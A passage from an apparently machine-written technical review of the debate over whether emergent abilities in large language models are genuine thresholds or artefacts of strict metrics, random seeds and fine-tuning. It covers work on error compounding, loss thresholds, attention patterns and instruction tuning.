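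These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Five of the 39 metrics measure gender bias, and few tasks can have used them, so the lack of jumps on them means little. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. If nine in ten did, then nine in ten emergent tasks would use them even if the metric made no difference. Many tasks were also written as multiple-choice questions from the start.

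The automatic measure has problems of its own. Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench's "breakthroughness". With $y_i$ as the score of the $i$-th model in order of size, it is

$$\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also presents BIG-Bench's measure of linearity, which uses the mean instead of the median.

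Because the formula uses a median, its result depends heavily on how much the scores vary before they rise. Six models that score 25.0, 25.1, 24.9, 25.0, 25.1 and 45.1 get a value of 202. Six that score 25, 26, 24, 25, 26 and 46 get only 22, although the final jump is 20 points in both cases. Small models often score exactly zero under exact match, so their scores don't vary and the formula divides by zero. This makes jumps under exact match look especially sudden. The formula also ignores the differences in size between the models. Schaeffer and colleagues treated its results as only suggestive, so they also used Wei's labels.

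"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that luck could have produced some of the jumps, since BIG-Bench allows so many combinations of task, metric and model family. The paper puts the number at about a million, but its own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. Luck might explain a jump on a task with 32 questions, but it can't explain Gopher's jump on MMLU, which has thousands.

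#### Metrics that give partial credit

Wei and colleagues found that jumps remained under BLEU and ROUGE, but Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these metrics are sharp too. BLEU scores matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and combines the four scores in a geometric mean, so if any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. A perfect copy of a three-word target therefore gets zero, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% made both BLEU and ROUGE fall steeply.

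This weakens one of the better arguments for emergence but doesn't refute it. Wei and colleagues also saw the jumps when they used BLEURT, a neural network that rates how well a text matches a reference, and the reply does not cover that metric.

#### Multiple-choice questions

The explanation is weaker for multiple-choice tasks, because they have no long answers in which errors can compound. Wei and colleagues had already called strict metrics "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks.

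Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice accuracy is a step function, since the score on a question changes from 0 to 1 when the model ranks the right option above the others. Zhao (2026) gives a simple case in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If an underlying score rises with the logarithm of model size, and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold, the result goes from 0 to 1 at a single size.

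That works for one question, but a test has many. On a test with two options per question, a model with no relevant ability gives the right option the higher probability on about half the questions, by varying margins. If the right option then becomes more probable relative to the wrong one on every question, the model soon gets the narrowly missed questions right, and accuracy starts to rise immediately. The threshold alone therefore doesn't produce a long flat stretch at 50%. A small test might, because luck typically moves the score on 100 such questions by about five points, enough to hide early gains. Otherwise, a flat stretch means the models' preference for the right answers must itself have been slow to develop. Schaeffer and other coauthors returned to multiple-choice scores in 2024.

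The direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. But a model's Brier score can improve just because its probabilities become less extreme, even if it gets no better at choosing the right answer. Wei and colleagues had found that LaMDA's probabilities did become less extreme. According to Havlík's summary, Du and colleagues object that a smooth metric means little without a comparison to the score from guessing.

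### Jumps made on purpose in image networks

If a metric can create a jump, it should be possible to create one where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained on a standard set of photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, that share rose sharply at a certain network size for some cutoffs.

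Networks that read handwritten characters gave a similar result. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of sets in which the network got every character right stayed low and then climbed steeply.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) adds that nobody had reported such jumps before because vision researchers use less strict metrics than language researchers do. The experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a leap, but not that this happened in any particular language model, because the researchers already knew the curve was smooth and picked a cutoff that would make it look abrupt. The characters in a set also came from separate images, so the errors were close to independent, whereas errors in the tokens of one answer usually are not.

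### Errors that depend on one another

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but say the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Later work on long calculations gives a rough idea of how much error this assumption introduces.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, had leading models of 2025 add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. One common mistake was to get a "close carry" wrong, by carrying a one when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. These mistakes were largely independent of each other, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability $e$ gets a sum with $n$ of them right about $(1-e)^n$ of the time. This has the form of $p^L$, but the exponent is the number of close carries, which is only about a fifth of the number of columns. With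 an error rate of 2%, a model would get 74% of 75-digit sums right, whereas applying that rate to every digit would give 22%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary text. It estimates that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge. The rest are easy to predict, and become easier as the text goes on.

The other common mistake, misaligning the two numbers, fits the theory much less well. Models sometimes lined up the numbers as if one of them had an extra zero at the end, which spoiled nearly every digit. Mistakes therefore tended to have either a small edit distance, from a bad carry, or a large one, from misalignment. If models above a certain size suddenly stopped misaligning numbers, edit distance would improve as abruptly as exact match. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes that Bie and colleagues could classify were misalignments.

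Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independence formula fits poorly. They tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts. In their alternative, small errors build up over the length $c$ of the task and spoil the answer when they pass a threshold. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, accuracy is

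$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{r\,c^2}\right)$$

If $r$ is 0.001, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. A model with independent errors that also got 67% at length 30 would get 88% at length 10 and 26% at length 100, so correlated errors make the fall steeper over this range. But a jump in accuracy still doesn't require a sudden change in the model. If $r$ shrinks smoothly from 0.01 to 0.0003 as models improve, accuracy at length 30 climbs from 11% to 98%. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument requires a steep relation between a smooth quantity and the score, and $p^L$ is only one example.

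### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

Schaeffer and colleagues describe improvement under smooth metrics as predictable. In the Stanford HAI article, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support this much confidence, because the team tested existing GPT-3 models and did not use the three smaller ones to forecast the score of the largest.

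Exact match is hard to forecast because, under this formula, a small error in $p$ can become a large error in the score. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and someone correctly predicts that the next model's $p$ will be between 0.96 and 0.98. Exact match could still be anywhere from 13% to 36%. Forecasters need to know $p$ more precisely when answers are longer.

Hu and colleagues used their smaller models to predict how their largest, with 2.4 billion parameters, would score on a set of programming problems before they trained it. The prediction was off by only 0.05%. This is evidence that a score can be predictable even when ordinary tests of small models show almost nothing, although a model with 2.4 billion parameters was small even in 2023.

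On some of their other tasks, success rates accelerated with scale in a way that doesn't fit the formula. The formula predicts that a plot of $\log(-\log(\text{success rate}))$ against $\log N$ is a straight line. Requiring more correct steps only moves the line up. If some steps improve faster than others, the line bends so that progress slows down. Hu and colleagues saw it bend the other way, and concluded that compounding over many steps could not explain the acceleration. They suggest that larger models may acquire additional internal circuits for the same task, but did not establish this.

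### Barak's hurdle

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a middle position on his blog, Windows on Theory. He compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short time. Someone who measured the height of the jumps would see no sudden change.

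Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear in this way, but he doesn't conclude that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. For such tasks, all-or-nothing scoring accurately describes what the user gets. If a task has 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly 12% of the time. At 95% the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Only the third model is good enough for a user who needs the right answer 80% of the time.

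Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't correct its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 7 steps for $p = 0.9$, 69 for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. The last improvement is less than one percentage point, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the same progress can look bounded or unbounded depending on whether someone plots the error rate, which can't fall below zero, or the length of the task, which has no upper limit.

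Sinha and colleagues also checked whether $p$ stays constant during a task. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering were not affected. For models without such reasoning, the formula therefore overestimates success on long tasks.

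Barak also argues that even an exact forecast of a model's loss might not let us predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't. The hurdle example is easy to understand because everyone knows to measure height, but people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it.

Measuring how well a model does each part of a task may not be enough to predict how well it does the whole task either. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a model over several rounds to write chains of computer commands. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on chains of six commands, 10.3 points on chains of five and at most 4.1 points on shorter ones. Slight improvements on each command would compound to produce roughly this pattern. But accuracy also rose on chains of four to six commands in which the model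 could already write each command correctly when tested separately. The model had become better at combining commands, which tests of individual commands would not have shown.

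## The view that real thresholds remain whatever the metric

On some tasks, jumps remain even when researchers use a metric that registers small improvements, which suggests that strict scoring doesn't cause every jump. Several teams have found abilities that stay absent for a long time and then appear, even when they measure the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Most of this evidence comes from testing models repeatedly during training, and less from comparing finished models of different sizes.

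### A threshold in pre-training loss

Parameter count is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B (2023), with 13 billion parameters, can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because its developers trained it on more text, which they also filtered better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute.

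They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture, because losses are only comparable under those conditions. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language, covering trivia, reading comprehension, common sense, exams and maths word problems.

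Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three main models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 shorter runs never got clearly above chance on any of these four.

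After the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the curve has a bend in it where one might expect a leap. With scores rescaled so that guessing gives zero, Du and colleagues describe it as

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. They then redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

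A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ towards a floor $L_\infty$, and a model gets below $\eta$ only if

$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

where $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants. More training text lowers the floor and so reduces the size needed. If $\alpha_N$ is 0.3 and the threshold is 2.2, for example, lowering the floor from 1.8 to 1.7 halves the required number of parameters. This would explain why different families of models leave chance at different sizes.

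The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to these experiments, because another tokenizer or body of text would give different losses for equally good models. Du and colleagues also examined published results for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and most of the points again fell on a single curve. But those results covered question answering and common sense, where scores improve steadily, so they support using loss as a measure of ability and provide little evidence about the threshold. The agreement between four datasets is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because one is a translation of another and the remaining two are both collections of exam questions.

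### The Brier score and guessing

To check whether accuracy had created the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this isn't progress on the task, even though it looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues had reported for LaMDA. Their version of the score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose that each of four options is correct equally often, and that a model ignores the question and always puts a probability of 1 on option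 A. When A is correct, the score is 0. Otherwise the model is off by 1 on A and by 1 on the correct option, which gives 2. The average is three quarters of 2, or 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 also ignores the question, but it scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2$, or 0.75.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
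| Always puts everything on A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Always gives each option 0.25, breaking ties at random | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Puts everything on one option and picks the right one 40% of the time | 40% | 0.40 | 1.2 |

A model that goes from the first row to the second halves its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Improvement therefore counts as learning only once the score drops below 0.75, and no model had scored below 0.75 before the threshold.

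The third row shows that this rule can be too harsh, since an overconfident model may know something and still score worse than 0.75. But this doesn't support the smooth reading of MMLU, because accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance. The probability of the correct option is the most convincing of the three metrics here, because a model that ignores the question gets 0.25 on average, however confident it is, when the correct answers are spread evenly across the options.

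Du and colleagues then applied the argument to LaMDA's smooth curves. Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted four tasks with two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues assumed the scores had been divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's scores looked too good otherwise. Guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA did better. If the assumption is right, most of the smooth improvement came from smaller models becoming less overconfident. But this would not show that the ability arrived suddenly, because one model above chance is not enough to determine how steep the rise was.

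### What keeps exam scores at chance

A real threshold in MMLU performance need not reflect a threshold in knowledge. On the standard test, a model has to answer with the letter of the correct option, so it must work out the answer and then match it to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls the second step "symbol binding". A model that can't match answers to letters will stay at chance on the letters under any metric, continuous or not.

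Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, scored three Chinchilla models both ways.

| Parameters | MMLU accuracy by letter | MMLU accuracy by text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The model with 7 billion parameters scored close to chance when it had to choose the letter of the answer, but somewhat better when scored on the wording. Lieberum and colleagues also built an artificial test that required no knowledge, in which the model only had to choose the option containing a given token. Only the largest model beat chance. They suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, so smaller models are trained on too few examples of the format.

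So the letter format hid some knowledge, but not most of what the largest model knew. When answers were scored by their text, accuracy still doubled between 7 and 70 billion parameters. These figures can't show whether the increase was sudden, because they include no model sizes in between.

Du and colleagues have some evidence that format isn't the full explanation. RACE, a reading-comprehension test they used, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, yet scores on it improved from the start. They suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires the model to know the subject, while RACE supplies an article to answer from. They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is Wu and Lo's finding that trends on easy and hard MMLU questions can cancel each other out.

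The maths problems have no answer letters to confuse the model. But Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, after the model wrote out its reasoning, so gradual progress on the individual steps might not show. The case for a threshold that remains when the metric changes therefore rests on the two exam benchmarks, where the answer format might matter.

### Luck between training runs

Each training run starts from random parameter values and usually processes its text in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs with the same data, size and settings but different seeds produce different models. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, and most plots of emergence show a single run at each size.

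*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes training small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that carried over to longer sums and others had failed, with few in between.

Here is an invented case in which successful runs score 90% and failures score 5%:

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
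|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Second | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Third | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Largest | 90% | 90% | 81.5% |

The odds of success do not change suddenly, but someone who trains one model per size will probably see a leap. The chance that it appears is 15% between the first two sizes, 34% between the second and third, and 23% between the third and the largest. About a quarter of the time, the plot would show a larger model failing at something a smaller one could do.

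The real networks behaved much like this. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Neither the average nor a single run is enough by itself, because networks rarely have the mediocre accuracy that the average suggests, and one run can't show how likely the other outcome was.

One change was sudden even across all the seeds. As the team added layers to the addition networks, a substantial number of runs first succeeded at three layers. In a similar experiment on counting, no single-layer network could handle sequences longer than those in training, however wide the layer was. These look like real minimum capacities. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a plot with one run per size would exaggerate how large a network needs to be.

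The networks still fell into two groups when the team replaced exact match with a continuous counterpart, the highest loss on any single token of each answer, so strict scoring did not create the groups. Contrary to the mirage view, individual networks do differ sharply in what they can do. But the size at which a given run succeeds depends partly on luck, which undermines the idea of a fixed critical scale.

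Luck could also explain some of the curves that fall before they rise. On the counting task, average accuracy dropped and then recovered as the networks got wider. Accuracy among the successful networks rose throughout, and the average dropped only because a smaller share of networks succeeded.

#### Do language models split in the same way?

Pre-training a large language model 80 times would be far too expensive, so the team instead took Qwen2.5 models, gave the final attention layer and the output layer new random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. The runs also formed clusters when measured by their loss on the answers.

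This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the split mainly reflected whether a model had learned the answer format. Guessing scores 25%, so a model near 0% must be failing to give a valid option.

In a more informative experiment, researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. Given "The dog that can't swim can run", a model following the correct rule moves the main verb's "can" to the front, whereas a model following the simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can't". Three-layer models got around 70% right on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models got 100%, and some got 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but the random seed affected which one.

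Broad benchmarks show much less variation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to get ten runs of each. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. They found only two outliers among the 50 runs, both with sudden spikes in training loss. They defined an outlier as a run more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. This definition could not have detected an even split, because with five successes and five failures every run lies about one standard deviation from the mean. But the accuracy curves were close together anyway.

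The individual answers were less stable. Runs with different seeds agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same total score but get different questions right. The total score on a benchmark that tests many separate skills would look steady even if learning each skill depended on luck.

### Attention patterns that form suddenly

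Measurements of behaviour alone can't explain why a particular run succeeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the same 50 Pythia runs. Their explanation concerns attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. The table of these weights for a given text is the head's attention pattern. A head that spreads its weights evenly only averages information from all the earlier tokens, while one that has learned to concentrate them on the right token can retrieve the information the model needs.

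Baherwani and colleagues used four simple tasks. In one, the model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. In the others, it finishes a word that appeared earlier, continues a numbered list, or works out who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John. For each run, the team looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

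Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

The probability of the correct token stayed low for most of the wait and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This measurement avoids both of the usual objections, because the metric is continuous and a single-token answer leaves no errors to compound. Probability does exaggerate suddenness a little. If the log-odds of the right answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong) rose steadily from −6 to 6 over a whole training run, the probability would take about half the run to climb from 5% to 95%. The rises in Pythia were much faster, mostly taking place within 1,000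 of the 143,000 training steps.

#### Transplanting the patterns

The team then tested whether the model had lacked the right attention patterns. They ran the first checkpoint that could do a task on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just before it, which could not yet do the task, and replaced the patterns of selected heads with the recorded ones, leaving all the model's parameters unchanged.

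Replacing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. So the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once the new patterns directed attention to it. Copying needed at least two kinds of head working together, one that attended to the previous token and one that found the token to copy.

This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed the attention and the answer changed with it. But they chose the 16 heads by measuring which ones helped most on that same prompt, which makes a good result more likely. The earlier checkpoint was also at most 1,000 steps behind, so the rest of the mechanism could have formed only shortly before.

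Artificial tasks let the team control the correct attention pattern. In one, a network read 16 random bits and had to output 16 new ones, each depending on three of the original bits. Its loss stayed level for long periods and fell in steps as it learned one output bit after another, in an order that varied with the seed. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct bits from the start, the plateaus disappeared.

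On another task, the network needed to look at only a few neighbouring cells in a row. With a row of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was no harder than for short rows. With the correct bias, the initial plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the row's length. Adding attention heads also helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find one. This would plausibly explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner, but the Pythia experiments do not test it.

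#### One prompt at a time

Each of the main Pythia results comes from a single prompt because, when the researchers tried several prompts for the same task, the probability rose sharply at different points in training for different prompts. The most important attention heads still overlapped about five times as much as chance would predict, so the prompts shared some machinery.

A test made of hundreds of such prompts might therefore show a fairly gradual rise. The experiments show sudden change at a finer level than a benchmark score, but not that benchmark scores jump for the same reason. All the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities, such as reasoning, in this way.

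### Training steps and model sizes

Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing smaller and larger models, whereas Baherwani and colleagues followed each model through training. Even the threshold that Du and colleagues reported comes mainly from checkpoints of three training runs, because none of their shorter runs crossed it.

A jump during training can also produce a jump across model sizes if larger models learn sooner. Suppose that every Pythia run stops at step 143,000, and that one model would gain an ability at step 150,000 and a slightly larger one at step 130,000. Only the larger model has the ability when training ends, so a plot against size shows a jump, even though the smaller model needed only 7,000 more steps.

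Loss would be a better horizontal axis than size in such a case, as Du and colleagues propose. But loss can't fully explain individual skills. Runs that differ only in their seed usually end with similar losses, yet in the smaller Pythia models some runs could copy a string and others couldn't. A loss threshold is easier to defend for a benchmark like MMLU, where thousands of questions average out chance differences between runs.

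Sudden change during training is a safety problem in its own right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, notes that testing intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the finished model if a capability can appear after a little more training. The review calls such changes phase transitions but doesn't assume that they are discontinuous, or that behaviour and internals change at the same moment. This caution is sensible because much of the evidence consists of fast changes seen at widely spaced checkpoints.

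### How small jumps add up to a smooth loss

Training loss can look smooth even if models acquire skills abruptly, because in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues each new piece of knowledge affects only some of the tokens, and the steps in the loss soon become too small to see. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, which in their theory makes the $k$-th piece relevant to a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. The hundredth piece then lowers the average loss by about 1/147 as much as the first, and the thousandth by about 1/1,800. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times the size holds ten times as many pieces, but the added pieces together remove only 17% of the loss that was still removable.

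The theory would also explain why scores jump on some tests but not others. Scores should improve suddenly on a test that relies on one piece, or on several that are about equally common in the training text. They should improve gradually if the pieces differ greatly in frequency, because the network learns them at widely separated scales.

Michaud and colleagues looked for such pieces in a small Pythia model by grouping tokens for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Baherwani and colleagues later tested that kind of skill directly with their numbered list and found that Pythia models acquire it abruptly. The sizes of the groups are weaker support because the method is imprecise. They fell off with a slope of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least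 0.2, so the result could also have fit a considerably different theory.

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They also trained only one model per size, and warned that some of the sharp drops on individual tokens might be noise between seeds. Later experiments with many seeds strengthen that concern, because a lucky run at one size can look like a threshold.

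*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and concludes that networks probably learn the pieces gradually and in parallel.

Results on grammar fit either version. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Accuracy on different points of grammar improved at different checkpoints while the training loss fell smoothly. For most of them, the gap in log-likelihood between the two sentences grew as accuracy rose, so the timing did not come from the scoring rule. But the gap may have grown slowly, and skills can improve at different times without any of them appearing suddenly.

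## The view that fine-tuning decides where the jump appears

Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU that remained when they changed the metric, but it may reflect how much the models had been trained on multiple-choice exams. Fine-tuning can provide that training, and if it lifts small models above chance, the size at which scores start to rise depends partly on the training data. Several teams have tested this by fine-tuning models of many sizes and checking where the jump appears.

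### Instruction tuning and model size

In the first large experiment, fine-tuning seemed to work only on large models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets reworded as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested the model only on clusters left out of its training. For example, they tested natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) on a version fine-tuned with no inference datasets. Without any solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

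They then repeated the tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Scores on the held-out tasks rose substantially for the two largest models and fell for the other three. Wei and colleagues therefore included instruction following in their 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, reporting that tuning hurt performance at $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and helped at $10^{23}$.

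Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks might fill a small model's entire capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported a counterexample in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on a similar mixture of datasets, and scores on held-out tasks improved even for the 3-billion-parameter version. Their main model, T0, had 11 billion parameters and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger.

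The T0 researchers saw two differences that could explain why their results disagreed with FLAN's. First, they fine-tuned T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole prompt before a decoder writes the answer, and which had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue text. Second, their prompts were more varied, because 36 contributors wrote them. Adding more prompts per dataset improved T0's results but had made almost no difference to FLAN's. The researchers did not test which difference mattered more.

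The capacity explanation looks doubtful given the results in *The Flan Collection* (2023), which reports tuning T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,873 tasks. For every size except the smallest, scores on held-out tasks were still rising at the largest number of tasks. The second-smallest model has only about 250 million parameters, so 40 tasks seem unlikely to use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion. Scores on the training tasks did peak at around 200 tasks and then decline, though less in larger models. Capacity may therefore limit how many tasks a model can do well at once, without preventing it from following new instructions.

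Further training can also damage a model that has capacity to spare. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which models continued pre-training in a new language. The models learned the language, but within 2,000 steps they lost almost all their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Something similar might have happened to the smaller FLAN models, though nobody has shown this.

Wei and colleagues cited T0 as a case in which researchers had brought an ability first found in large models to a smaller one.

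### Base models with examples, tuned models with instructions

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024, first released in 2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues separated instruction tuning from the use of solved examples in the prompt, two factors that plots of emergence often combine. They reasoned that if scale alone gives a model an ability, a large base model should show it without instruction tuning or solved examples.

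Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments and concluded that most supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Base models given no examples generally failed at tasks that required more than recall. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning when it gets only an instruction.

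This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues, who defined most of their emergent abilities by performance with examples in the prompt. In-context learning also requires a sufficiently large model, so the explanation partly replaces many unexplained abilities with one general one. That would still matter for forecasting, because an improvement in one general skill could raise scores on dozens of tasks at once. A base model that fails without examples may also still have the ability, because it may be continuing the text instead of answering. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using a score that accepts differently worded answers, but that doesn't help if the model never attempts an answer.

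Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, tested the idea further in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They produced 90 instruction-tuned models from LLaMA-2 and Mistral base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The base models received solved examples and the tuned models only instructions, and the two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks. Changes to the prompt also affected both kinds of model similarly. For example, both did worse when the team replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2".

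In another test, they trained models to write examples of a task before answering it, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model's scores again followed a similar pattern. A tuned model can therefore turn an instruction into useful examples, as the in-context learning explanation predicts. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model's own answer may not depend on the examples it writes.

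A correlation between tasks is weak evidence that tuning adds nothing, because the rank correlation would be perfect even if tuning raised every score by 20 points. The results on six BIG-Bench tasks, three of which Wei and colleagues had called emergent, are more relevant. On these, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve with examples. But six tasks is a small sample, and the models had only supervised fine-tuning on 37 tasks, so the result does not cover reinforcement learning or more extensive post-training. Tuned models also did best on tasks from their tuning data and worst on tasks unlike any in it, which suggests that tuning taught them something about particular tasks.

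### Giving every model the same practice

Base models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this preparation "training on the test task". A developer may do this legitimately by including question-and-answer data in pre-training or choosing data that improves benchmark scores, whereas training on leaked test questions is cheating.

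They evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their accuracy $A$:

$$A = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

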